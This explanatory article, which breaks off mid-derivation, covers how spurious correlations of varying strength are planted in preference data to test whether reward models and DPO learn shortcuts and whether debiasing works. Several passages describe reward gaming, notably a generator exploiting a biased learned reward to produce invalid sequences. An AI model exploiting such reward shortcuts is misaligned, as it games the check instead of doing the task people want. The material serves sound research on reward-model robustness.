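# Varying the strength of a spurious correlation in preference data to test reward model debiasing

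## How a correlation sweep in preference data is built

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores a language model's responses, giving higher scores to those people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to reproduce their choices, and a language model then learns to write responses that score highly. The responses people prefer may also be longer on average, contain more lists, or agree with the user more often, and a reward model can learn to score those features instead of quality. Researchers call the association between such a feature and people's choices a spurious correlation. A shortcut is an irrelevant feature that predicts the preference label in training and that a model may use in place of quality.

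A correlation sweep measures how consistently an irrelevant feature must accompany the preferred response before a reward model relies on it. Experimenters choose a feature, arrange the training pairs so that it goes with the preferred response at a known rate, train a reward model, and repeat this at other rates. They then test each model on pairs in which the association is absent or reversed. They can test a debiasing method (a training technique meant to stop a model from using the feature) at the same series of rates. Debiasing is hardest when the correlation is nearly perfect, because the training data then contain few or no pairs that show the feature to be irrelevant.

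### Learning scores from pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response A and a rejected response B. The reward model computes scores R(x, A) and R(x, B), and the Bradley-Terry model turns them into a probability: P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training minimises the average of −log σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B)) over all pairs. This loss is large when the model confidently ranks a pair incorrectly and close to zero when it confidently ranks the pair correctly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which uses the same loss to train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the score of a response y with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the response's probability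 under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting version, and β is a constant that controls how far the two may drift apart. A DPO model therefore contains an implicit reward model, which can learn shortcuts from the same pairs.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If a feature adds a fixed amount to the score of any response that has it, that amount cancels in every pair where both responses have the feature or neither does, so these pairs carry no information about how large the amount should be. Only pairs where exactly one response has the feature provide evidence for or against a shortcut, so a description of a planted correlation starts by counting them.

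### Strength and prevalence

The core signal is the property that ought to decide the preference, such as correctness or helpfulness. A planted feature is an irrelevant property, such as a fixed phrase or an emoji, that experimenters add so that it accompanies the preferred response. Prevalence, q, is the share of all pairs that are one-sided, meaning that exactly one response has the feature. Strength, s, is the share of one-sided pairs in which the preferred response has it. At s = 0.5 the feature does not help predict the label, and at s = 1 the preferred response has the feature in every one-sided pair. One-sided pairs in which the rejected response has the feature are called counterexample pairs, and a dataset of N pairs contains N × q × (1 − s) of them.

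In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with q = 0.5, the feature separates the two responses in 5,000 pairs. At strength 0.9, the preferred response has the feature in 4,500 of these, which leaves 500 counterexamples. At 0.99 there are 50, and at 1 there are none. Raising the strength from 0.9 to only 0.99 therefore removes 90% of the evidence against the shortcut. A sweep in even steps of 0.1 reveals little about strengths between 0.9 and 1, where debiasing is hardest.

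Prevalence (q) is set separately from strength (s). Fifty counterexample pairs in 10,000 can come from q = 0.5 with s = 0.99, or from q = 0.1 with s = 0.95. In the first dataset, 4,950 pairs support the shortcut, and in the second only 950 do. Prevalence also matters when s = 1. If q = 0.5, a model that used only the feature would have to guess on half of the pairs, so training still pushes it to learn the core signal. If q = 1, the feature fits every label, so training gives the model no incentive to learn the core signal.

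*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) varies prevalence while keeping strength fixed. In one of its examples, 90% of the correct answers contain a random date such as 1947 and none of the incorrect answers do, so s = 1 and q = 0.9. Planting the date in 10% of correct answers would lower q to 0.1 but leave s at 1, because the incorrect answers would still never contain one.

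Spurious correlations in natural preference data also have a strength and a prevalence, although no experimenter sets them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted several features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list-style formatting, people chose that response 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These are strengths of about 0.66 and 0.54 as defined here, far below the values used in most experiments that plant a correlation.

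### Planting by coin flips, by filtering and by graded scores

Many experimenters do not set s and q directly. They add a phrase to each preferred response with probability p and to each rejected response with probability r. If the two additions are independent, the preferred response alone has the phrase with probability p(1 − r), and the rejected response alone has it with probability r(1 − p). It follows that

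q = p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)

s = p(1 − r)/q

An 80/20 planting, with p = 0.8 and r = 0.2, has q = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and s = 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. The strength is higher than 0.8 because pairs in which both or neither response has the phrase are not counted. A symmetrical planting with a strength of 0.9 would need p = 0.75 and r = 0.25. When r is zero, as with the planted dates, the strength is 1 whatever the value of p.

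Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, used an 80/20 recipe of this kind with the prefix "Sure, here is the response:". Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, had earlier added "Yes, you are right." at the same two rates, but their description could also mean that a single draw decided which response in each pair received the phrase. In that case q = 1 and s = 0.8, and 10,000 pairs would contain 2,000 counterexample pairs, compared with 400 under independent draws. Two experiments reported as 80/20 could therefore differ fivefold in how much evidence their models had against the shortcut.

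Filtering can create a correlation without changing the text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) did this with restaurant reviews, where the task was to predict sentiment and the shortcut was any mention of ambiance. The experimenters kept positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that did not, and removed the rest from training. This produced a perfect correlation in natural prose, and they used 4,279 counterexamples as test cases. However, filtering shrinks the training set, and the remaining reviews may differ from the removed ones in other ways. Planting a phrase in the text avoids both problems, but a model may detect it more easily than anything in ordinary writing.

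Some features, such as length or any quality that annotators rate on a scale, come in degrees, so it no longer makes sense to ask which response "has" the feature. Experimenters can instead calculate, for each pair, the difference between the two responses on the core score and the difference on the other score, and control the correlation ρ between those differences. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows how ρ affects the number of informative pairs, in which the two scores favour opposite responses. If the differences follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at ρ = 0, about 30% at ρ = 0.6 and about 14% at ρ = 0.9.

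Those disagreeing pairs serve as counterexamples. When both scores favour the same response, any reward that gives positive weight to each score ranks the pair correctly, so the pair does not help determine how to divide the weight between them. When there are few disagreeing pairs, the estimated weights become erratic and sensitive to outliers. The formula also shows that ρ and s are different scales, and that a sweep ending at ρ = 0.9 stops well short of the extreme. If the core score alone decides the label, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a strength of about 0.86, and a strength of 0.99 would require a correlation above 0.999.

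According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a paper about training on ties (pairs of equally good responses), Moya and colleagues (2026) traced DPO models' reliance on shortcuts to two quantities: the average excess of the feature in preferred responses, and the correlation between the feature and the core signal. Graded scores usually create both, but independent coin flips create only the first, an excess of p − r, because the flips don't depend on how much better the preferred response is.

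### Matched, neutral and reversed test sets

The meaning of a trained model's accuracy depends on the test pairs. A matched test set has the same correlation as the training data. In a neutral test set, the feature is equally likely to go with the better or worse response, so s = 0.5. In a reversed test set, the feature goes with the worse response, so a model that relies on it picks the wrong response.

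Three hypothetical models show how the sets differ. The first ignores the feature and ranks 70% of all pairs correctly. The second picks the response with the feature whenever exactly one has it, and ranks 70% of the remaining pairs correctly. The third is overcorrected. It picks the response without the feature whenever exactly one has it, and also ranks 70% of the remaining pairs correctly. In this example, the matched set has q = 0.5 and s = 0.99, the neutral set has q = 0.5, and the reversed set contains only counterexample pairs.

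| Test set | Ignores the feature | Follows the feature | Picks against the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 70% | 84.5% | 35.5% |
| Neutral | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Reversed | 70% | 0% | 100% |

On the matched set, the shortcut raises accuracy by almost 15 points, so a developer who tested only on a random held-out part of the training data would choose the worst of the three models for ordinary use. The reversed set reveals that model's reliance on the shortcut, but the overcorrected model scores perfectly on it despite its own fault. Both errors lower accuracy on the neutral set, but the score doesn't show which error a model has made.

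A neutral test set also dilutes the effect. Yang and colleagues tested their reward models by adding the prefix to preferred and rejected responses alike, with probability 0.3. By the conversion above, q is 0.42, and only 21% of the test pairs have the prefix on the rejected response alone. If a model that would otherwise score 70% always chose the response with the prefix when only one had it, it would still score about 62%. A modest fall in accuracy is therefore compatible with complete reliance on the prefix in those pairs.

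Experiments confirm that matched accuracy can hide the problem. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar raised the training correlation between two quality scores from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on matched pairs, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the scores conflicted. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) describes an earlier, more extreme case. A reward function learned to judge whether number sequences were valid from biased data, in which the absence of repeats among the last nine numbers predicted validity. It reached 99.9% accuracy on a test split of the same data. A generator trained to maximise its reward then exploited this pattern, and 92.8% of the generated sequences that had the pattern were invalid.

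The fair baseline for the reversed accuracy of a model trained at high correlation is the accuracy of a model trained without the correlation and tested on the same reversed pairs. Even at a training correlation of zero, the models of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did about five points worse on conflicting pairs than on matched ones. There was no correlation for them to learn, so the gap probably arose because conflicting pairs are harder. When two scores that both count towards the label favour different responses, the better response leads by a smaller margin. The gain from a debiasing method is the debiased model's accuracy minus the ordinary model's on pairs that break the training correlation.

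### Accuracy and reliance

These figures measure whether a model ranks pairs correctly, but they don't show how much of its error comes from the feature, since a model can also fail on reversed pairs because it has learned little about quality. To measure reliance on the feature, experimenters change it in a response, hold everything else as constant as they can, and check whether the model's preference changes.

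Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by having a language model rewrite a response to amplify one feature, such as list formatting, and then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had been through rewriting. The "skew rate" is the share of such pairs in which the model under test prefers the amplified version. For lists it was 89.5%, while people had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time in the training sample. The two percentages come from different kinds of pairs, but the gap fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' suggestion that reward models amplify mild regularities in their data. Yang and colleagues used a simpler check for length, averaging the scores of responses within bands of similar length. This needs no rewriting, but it cannot separate the effect of length from that of whatever else varies with it.

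High reliance on structure is not always an error, because some readers do find a list more useful. The human majority in the same experiment also tended to prefer the structured versions, and the reward models disagreed with it on only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five features. After Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models against the features, disagreement with people over structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, which they attributed to overcorrection. Planted features remove this ambiguity. Nobody needs a random date in an answer, so any preference for it is a mistake, and the experimenter knows how often the training data favored it. However, planted features cannot show how a model treats properties that are partly relevant, as length and formatting often are.

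### Origins in classification research

The design comes from research on whether classifiers label examples by their defining features or by features that merely accompany them. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) gathered examples from different environments so that the spurious correlation would vary, and Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens as the majority of examples that follow the correlation grows. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) brought several of these explanations together using synthetic data with two binary properties, one to predict and one available as a shortcut. They varied the share of training examples in which they broke the link between the two. On easy tasks, where a straight line separates the classes, ordinary training resisted the shortcut until about 99% of the examples came from the correlated source. When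 the classes overlapped, so that the core features could not predict the label perfectly, models trained with few link-breaking examples became vulnerable, larger networks more so than smaller ones. Reward models seem closer to this second case, since the ordinary model of Yang and colleagues agreed with human rankings on only 70.6% of held-out dialogue pairs, even without a planted phrase. Outside preference data, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found a lower threshold in a language model trained with reinforcement learning to use a search tool. A superficial cue in the prompt led to needless searches on mathematics problems once at least 80% of the training examples with the cue called for a search, and had little effect at 70% or below. Thresholds this far apart suggest that the switch point, the correlation strength above which a model follows the shortcut when it conflicts with the core signal,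 depends on how well the core signal predicts the label.

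## What a linear model predicts as the correlation grows

A linear reward model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results. When two cues favour different responses, the model gives a higher score to the response favoured by the cue with the larger weight. For one core cue and one planted feature, Bayes' rule gives the exact ideal weights, which determine the switch point. The two-cue calculations here are simple arithmetic, not published results. They give a baseline for a published theory of how preference optimisation learns spurious features and for its accompanying experiments.

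### Two cues and the switch point

Suppose that every preference pair has a core cue, which points to the preferred response with probability a. In one-sided pairs, a planted feature points to the preferred response with probability s, which is the feature's strength. Suppose also that the core cue and the feature are independent given the label, so that among pairs with the same label, the core cue is right equally often whether or not the feature is right. This holds if the feature is planted by coin flips after the labels are known.

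Before looking at either cue, the odds that people preferred response A are even. A core cue that points to A multiplies the odds by a/(1 − a), and a planted feature on A multiplies them by s/(1 − s). Cues that point to B divide by the same amounts. In logarithms, the factors become sums:

log-odds that A is preferred = c × ln(a/(1 − a)) + f × ln(s/(1 − s))

Here c is +1 if the core cue points to A and −1 if it points to B. Likewise, f is +1 if the planted feature points to A, −1 if it points to B, and 0 if both responses or neither has it. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two responses' scores, so a linear reward model can match this formula exactly. Its ideal weights are ln(a/(1 − a)) for the core cue and ln(s/(1 − s)) for the planted feature. The planted feature has the larger weight when s exceeds a, so the switch point is s = a.

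If the core cue is right 75% of the time, its weight is ln 3, or 1.10. A planted feature has a weight of 2.20 at strength 0.9 and 4.60 at strength 0.99. When the cues conflict at strength 0.9, the response with the feature leads by 1.10 points and is preferred 75% of the time. At 0.99, it is preferred 97% of the time. A model that follows the feature in these pairs therefore makes the best available prediction for its training distribution, but it gets every pair wrong on a reversed test set.

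The fall from 75% to zero is sudden because this core cue is equally strong in every pair. In real pairs, one response may be far better than the other or only slightly better. If the evidence from the core cue instead follows a normal distribution, with the same accuracy of 75%, reversed accuracy declines smoothly, because the feature overrides weak core evidence first and stronger evidence as the correlation grows.

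| Strength s | Ideal weight of the feature | Reversed accuracy, all-or-nothing core cue | Reversed accuracy, graded core cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 75% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0% | 0.3% |

Even an ideal learner's accuracy could therefore decline gradually in a real sweep, and it need not cross 50% when the correlation strength equals a.

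The same arithmetic may explain part of the amplification that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. List formatting had a strength of 0.655 in their sample, which corresponds to a weight of only 0.64. But their test pairs differed mainly in formatting, and when two responses differ in little else, any positive weight on lists is enough to make the model prefer the list. A model that had correctly learned a mild regularity could therefore prefer the structured version nearly every time.

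### Prevalence and the amount of data

Prevalence does not appear in either weight. In pairs that are not one-sided, the feature cancels from the score difference, so the average loss has two parts:

average loss = (1 − q) × loss from the core cue alone + q × loss from both cues

A core weight of ln(a/(1 − a)) minimises the first part. The same core weight and a feature weight of ln(s/(1 − s)) minimise the second. Changing q affects how much each part counts but does not change the best weights, as long as q is above zero and s is below 1.

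Prevalence does change how precisely a learner can estimate the feature's weight. If the learner counts how often the feature is right, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1/√(Nqs(1 − s)) for N pairs. At strengths close to 1, this is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of counterexample pairs. With 10,000 pairs and a strength of 0.99, the standard error is 0.14 at q = 0.5 and 0.32 at q = 0.1. Both are small compared with a weight of 4.60, so the learner would reliably follow the feature in either dataset.

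A small dataset may contain no counterexamples. A set of 1,000 pairs with q = 0.1 and s = 0.99 contains one on average, and has about a 37% chance of containing none. If there are none, the observed strength is 1 and the training loss keeps falling however large the feature's weight grows, so only early stopping or a penalty on large weights limits the weight.

### The log-linear theory

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyzed a log-linear policy with many features. The probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where φ is a list of numerical features and θ is a list of weights. They divide φ into core features, which determine the true quality of a response, and spurious features, which do not. They assume that changing the spurious features while holding the core features fixed would not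 change people's preferences.

For each pair, let Δφ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected response, and let θ̃ be the model's weights minus the reference model's weights. DPO's score difference is βθ̃·Δφ, and training is a logistic regression on Δφ. A linear reward model is the special case with β = 1 and reference weights of zero, so the analysis covers both DPO and reward modeling.

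Logistic regression generally has no closed-form solution. Moya and colleagues therefore assume that score differences (margins) are small, and replace σ(z) with the straight line 1/2 + z/4. Setting the gradient to zero gives

θ̃* = (2/β) Σ⁻¹μ

where μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is the matrix of average products of its entries. With one core feature (c) and one spurious feature (s), the spurious weight works out as

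θ̃ₛ* = (2/β) × (Σ_cc μₛ − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σₛₛ − Σ_cs²)

The numerator contains both sources of reliance: mean bias (the term with μₛ), which is the feature's average excess in preferred responses, and leakage (the term with Σ_cs), which is its correlation with the core feature. Their theorem is that if μₛ or Σ_cs is non-zero, the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero, meaning it is zero only when the terms cancel. Leakage enters with a minus sign, so a feature that accompanies quality but has no average excess in preferred responses gets a negative weight.

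An important exception arises when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula using core features alone and the model observes all of those features. Logistic regression with unlimited data then gives the spurious features a weight of exactly zero, however closely they track quality, which is a standard property of the method. The linearised formula gives the same result for normally distributed features, because mean bias and leakage cancel. Correlation with quality does harm when the model misses or misreads some core features, as any real reward model will, and the spurious feature supplies part of the missing information. The exception does not cover features planted according to the label, because they carry information about the label that an imperfect core cue does not.

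The theory also describes the start of training. At the reference weights, every pair has a predicted probability of 0.5, and the first gradient step moves the weights in proportion to μ. For a planted feature, μₛ is q(2s − 1), the average excess of the feature in preferred responses. For the core cue, the excess is 2a − 1, or 0.5 when a is 0.75. Adding a planted phrase independently to preferred responses with probability 80% and to rejected responses with probability 20% gives it an excess of 0.6, so it gains weight faster than the core cue from the first step. A feature with a prevalence of 0.1 has an excess of at most 0.1, so it gains weight much more slowly at first, even at a strength of 1. Prevalence therefore matters in a model that stops training early, although it does not affect the ideal weights.

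### More data and the shift at deployment

μ and Σ are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so a larger sample gives more accurate estimates of them but does not change their values. Collecting more comparisons from the same distribution therefore does not remove the model's reliance on the spurious feature, as *Selective Tie Learning* also notes. In the two-cue example, extra pairs at strength 0.9 bring the feature's weight closer to 2.20, although the best weight for a neutral test set is zero.

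Moya and colleagues write the shortfall at deployment as the sum of a shift term and an estimation term. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for the deployment distribution and the best weights for the training distribution. The estimation term is the further loss from having only n training pairs, and their bound on it depends on the quantity

Γₙ = 2β√(2(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + B√λ

where d is the number of features, δ is the probability that the bound fails, B limits the size of the weights, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With the settings of one of their experiments (d = 10, δ = 0.05, β = 1, B = 1, λ = 0.0001), Γₙ falls from 0.73 at 200 pairs to 0.06 at 50,000. The shift term does not contain n. The bound also needs the two distributions to be similar enough for errors measured under one to limit errors under the other.

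Learning a spurious weight does not by itself cause a loss at deployment. If the average core differences stay the same, the training objective changes by approximately

(β/2) × θ̃ₛ·(μₛ at deployment − μₛ in training)

When the spurious averages also stay the same, the drop is zero, and the learned shortcut still improves predictions. When the correlation disappears, the spurious part of the score no longer favours either side on average, but it still varies from pair to pair and adds noise. When the correlation reverses, the average contribution of the spurious features changes sign, and the drop is twice the original benefit. With several spurious features, the correlation can also rotate, so that some learned weights help while others hurt.

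This objective depends on confidence as well as ranking, so it can worsen even when accuracy doesn't fall. In the two-cue example with a = 0.75 and s = 0.7, the model still follows the core cue whenever the two cues conflict. Reversed accuracy stays at 75%, but the model's confidence in a conflicting pair is only 56%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see no sign of the feature until its strength passed the switch point.

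### Linear models, neural networks and a language model

The linear experiments used five core and five spurious features with 10,000 training pairs. The size of the learned spurious weights matched the closed-form prediction when margins were small, but the formula underestimated it when margins were larger. Moya and colleagues restored the fit by multiplying the prediction by (1/4)/ζ, where ζ is the average slope of the sigmoid at the trained model's margins. This correction needs the trained model, so it cannot predict the weights from the data alone.

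They also followed the weights through training with β = 0.5, using 15,000 steps of gradient descent and 30 random seeds in each of three settings:

- In the first, they drew feature differences directly from a normal distribution with a non-zero mean. Margins stayed below 1, and the weights approached the predicted values.
- In the second, core and spurious features were correlated, but only core features decided the labels. The spurious weights rose, overshot and then drifted down, finishing above the closed-form predictions. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to margins above 1. The rise and fall also fits the exception described above, because the average excess pushes the weights up at first, while the exact solution for such data is zero.
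- In the third, the labels depended on both sets of features. Margins were well above 1, and only the corrected formula matched the result.

Moya and colleagues tested the claim about data in another linear experiment, with a training correlation of 0.75 and the opposite sign in the shifted test set. They increased the training set from 200 to 50,000 pairs and tested on 20,000 pairs from each distribution. Accuracy rose slightly on the matched pairs. On the shifted pairs, it levelled off just below chance, while the error in the estimated weights kept shrinking at the expected rate of 1/√n.

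The neural network experiment used a hidden quality score, ten noisy core features, ten spurious features with a correlation of 0.9, and one extra shortcut. A fixed random network then mixed all of these together, so the model being trained had no separate core and spurious inputs. A three-layer network trained on ordinary pairs was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they opposed it. It was right only about 25% of the time when the correlation was reversed, and this accuracy stayed roughly flat as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

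The settings make that outcome unsurprising. The extra shortcut had a coefficient of 6.0 and noise of 0.15, against noise of 1.0 on each core feature. If the shortcut was computed as quality times 6.0 plus the noise, it tracked quality almost exactly and was more reliable than all ten core features combined. Under the two-cue rule, a good learner should have relied on it.

The language model experiment is closer to practice. Moya and colleagues wrote descriptions of pairs of hotels and used a formula to label the better one, based on price, distance, star rating and the amenities a particular traveller wanted. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, had no effect on the label but tended to be better in better hotels. The researchers set the strength of this correlation to 0.99 and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open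 model from Meta, with DPO (β = 0.1) for one epoch on 5,000 pairs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Each test set contained 2,000 pairs.

| Relation between irrelevant details and quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.25% |
| Removed | 74.00% |
| Reversed | 64.20% |

Reversing the correlation lowered accuracy by 28 points, but the model still chose the better hotel in most pairs. A learner that relied only on the seven details would have been wrong nearly every time. Position in the prompt also affected the result. In the reversed test, accuracy was 55.72% for hotel A and 72.76% for hotel B, a gap of 17 points, compared with five in the matched test. The reported overall accuracy of 74.00% with the correlation removed is doubtful because it is lower than the accuracy for both hotel A (74.48%) and hotel B (77.81%), which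 is impossible if all three figures describe the same answers.

The experiments support the claim that models learn spurious correlations and still rely on them in larger samples. They do not locate a switch point, because none of them shows how a model's choices change as the training correlation rises in steps. The language model results come from a single training size, so the evidence that more data fails to help comes only from the linear models and the small neural networks. Moya and colleagues found that tie training, which adds pairs of equally good options with random labels, reduced reliance on the spurious correlation in all three kinds of model.

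### Where the approximation fails

The small-margin assumption fails at moderate strengths. Moya and colleagues calculate that the straight line stays within 0.02 of the sigmoid for margins up to 1, and within 0.12 for margins up to 2. The ideal weight of a planted feature passes 1 at a strength of 0.73. At a strength of 0.9, the weight is 2.20, for which the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.9 and the straight line gives an impossible 1.05. At 0.99, the straight line gives 1.65. Choosing a smaller β does not avoid the problem, because the best weights grow in proportion to 1/β, so the margin stays the same. In the linear experiments, a small β did produce small margins, but there β also entered the formula that generated the labels, so lowering it made the labels noisier.

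Applying the linearised formula to the two-cue example shows what goes wrong. The figures below give each cue's contribution to the score difference when a = 0.75 and every pair is one-sided.

| Strength s | Feature, exact | Core cue, exact | Feature, linearised | Core cue, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
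| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.10 | 1.93 | 0.05 |

The linearised version puts the switch point in the right place here, but it gets the weights wrong at high strengths. The exact weight of the core cue stays at 1.10 throughout, while the feature's weight rises without limit. In the approximation, the feature's contribution levels off at 2 and the core cue's falls to zero. The curvature correction cannot fix this, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. The linearised switch point also depends on prevalence, q, moving from 0.75 at q = 1 to 0.78 at q = 0.5 and approaching 0.83 as q nears zero. An experimenter who used the formula to interpret a sweep could mistake this artefact for a real effect of prevalence.

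At s = 1 there may be no unique solution. Moya and colleagues built a small reward-learning example in which a useful feature with a true weight of 0.1 always appeared together with an irrelevant one. Such data determine only the sum of the two weights. Gradient descent from zero would give each feature a weight of 0.05, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the split. The learned policy picked the highest-scoring response, so even a small misplaced weight could reverse a close choice.

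At the opposite limit, as a approaches 1, the core cue becomes perfect and its ideal weight grows without bound, so an ideal learner never switches to a planted feature with a strength below 1. The hotel labels came close to this case because they followed directly from facts in the descriptions, but the trained model still lost 28 points when the correlation reversed. It had to combine price, distance, rating and amenities correctly after seeing only 5,000 pairs, and its estimates of quality were less reliable than the labelling formula. The relevant value of a is therefore how often this particular model, after this amount of training, can identify the better response from the core features, and that value may not be high even when the labels are clean.

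### Ease of extraction

In the two-cue model, the learner detects both cues equally well, but in practice a model can find a fixed phrase far more easily than it can judge whether an argument is sound. Research on classifiers examined this difference before the preference experiments did. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) added two exclamation marks to sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The marks appeared in 25% of examples, and 90% of those were labeled neutral.

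Joshi and colleagues then measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from the trained model's internal representation. Their measure, compression, is higher when the classifier needs less information to recover the feature. It was 47.6 for the exclamation marks and 3.5 for lexical overlap, the share of words that the two sentences have in common. Part of that difference comes from training, which makes a feature more prominent in the representation when the feature helps to predict the label. When Joshi and colleagues removed training examples until the marks no longer predicted the label, compression for the marks fell to 10.2, still about three times the figure for overlap, and the classifier could still detect them with 97.7% accuracy. A model may therefore continue to represent a feature clearly after the feature stops being useful, so being easy to recover is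 not by itself evidence that the model relies on a feature.

They also varied the correlation directly, in artificial sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label depended on whether the first two symbols matched, and the presence of the symbol "2" was irrelevant. That symbol became harder to extract as its correlation with the label weakened. In another task, the presence of "2" reversed the correct answer. The symbol then stayed easy to extract at every correlation strength, including 0.5, because the label could not be determined without it. Joshi and colleagues call such features necessary and give negation words as a natural example. The switch point has no clear meaning for necessary features, because their effect depends on the rest of the text, so no fixed weight can be right.

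*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that ease of extraction also matters when a language model learns from rewards. It compared target and spurious features in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by the length of description needed to recover each one. Across four tasks, the description for the spurious feature was between 0.29 and 3.42 times as long as the one for the target, so spurious features are not always easier to extract. A model may therefore rely less on a subtle planted pattern than on an obvious phrase planted at the same strength.

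In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) give the most direct evidence that this can move the switch point. They generated classification data with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was equally or less predictive. They made the shortcut easier to read by increasing its numerical size, and compared each trained model with the statistically optimal classifier. Neural networks could prefer the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, for example when it had 85% predictivity and 64 times the core feature's scale. In the terms used here, the switch point had fallen below a. An image classifier showed the same tendency when the shortcut was a larger object in the picture.

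Linear models were relatively unbiased in these tests. A fully trained linear model can compensate for a feature that is twice as large by halving its weight, but early in training it has not yet done so. Doubling a feature's size doubles its gradient, and the resulting weight then acts on a doubled input, so the feature's first contribution to the score is four times as large. In the two-cue example with every pair one-sided, the doubled feature would therefore contribute more than the other cue after the first step at any strength above about 0.56. Networks with nonlinear layers stayed biased, and Hermann and colleagues found that the bias grew with depth. Since reward models are deep nonlinear networks, they may begin to follow a conspicuous phrase at a strength below a, unless the phrase is too rare or training is too short.

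## UltraFeedback with correlations from 0 to 0.9 between two quality scores

In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between two properties that both count towards the label, one three times as much as the other. The data contain no planted feature, but a reward model trained on them can still give the two properties the wrong weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much accuracy the model loses when the two properties rarely favour different responses in training.

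### The scores and the labels

The responses come from UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset of 63,967 prompts, each with four responses sampled from a pool of 17 language models. OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than people, scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The four responses to each prompt form six pairs, which gives about 384,000 pairs for building training sets with different correlations.

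Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used two of the four scores and defined the true reward themselves:

reward = 0.25 × truthfulness + 0.75 × instruction-following

The response with the higher reward is labelled as preferred, and ties are broken at random. Suppose response A leads by one point on instruction-following and response B leads by two points on truthfulness. A wins by 0.75 to 0.5. If B leads by three points on truthfulness, the rewards are equal. Scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so the largest possible lead is four points. B needs that lead on truthfulness to overcome a one-point deficit on instruction-following, and it can never overcome a larger deficit. When the two scores favour different responses, instruction-following therefore nearly always decides the label, and truthfulness matters mainly when the instruction-following scores are equal.

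Each training set contained 15,000 pairs. The researchers varied the correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following. The main text mentions five training sets and the appendix four, and the results cover correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For each correlation, the researchers trained a small neural network three times from different random starting points. Its input was an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model (here Meta's Llama-3-8B) computes to represent a text. They trained only the network and kept the embeddings fixed.

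### A steady decline

The researchers tested each network on matched pairs and on a set containing only disagreeing pairs, where the correlation between the score differences was −0.8.

| Training correlation | Matched pairs | Disagreeing pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 points |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 points |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 points |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 points |

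Accuracy on disagreeing pairs falls by 2.5, 2.3 and 1.9 points over the three steps in correlation. The decline is nearly linear, with no sudden change at any correlation, and accuracy stays above chance throughout.

The accuracy gap between matched and disagreeing pairs was already 4.8 points at zero correlation, because disagreeing pairs are harder to rank. Only its growth to 9.8 points can be attributed to the correlation. Compared with the network trained at zero correlation, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on disagreeing pairs and 1.7 points on matched pairs.

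### Counting the disagreeing pairs

The arcsine formula for the share of disagreeing pairs, which assumes normally distributed differences, follows from a short geometric argument. Let I be the difference on instruction-following and T the difference on truthfulness, each scaled to a variance of 1. Then T can be written as

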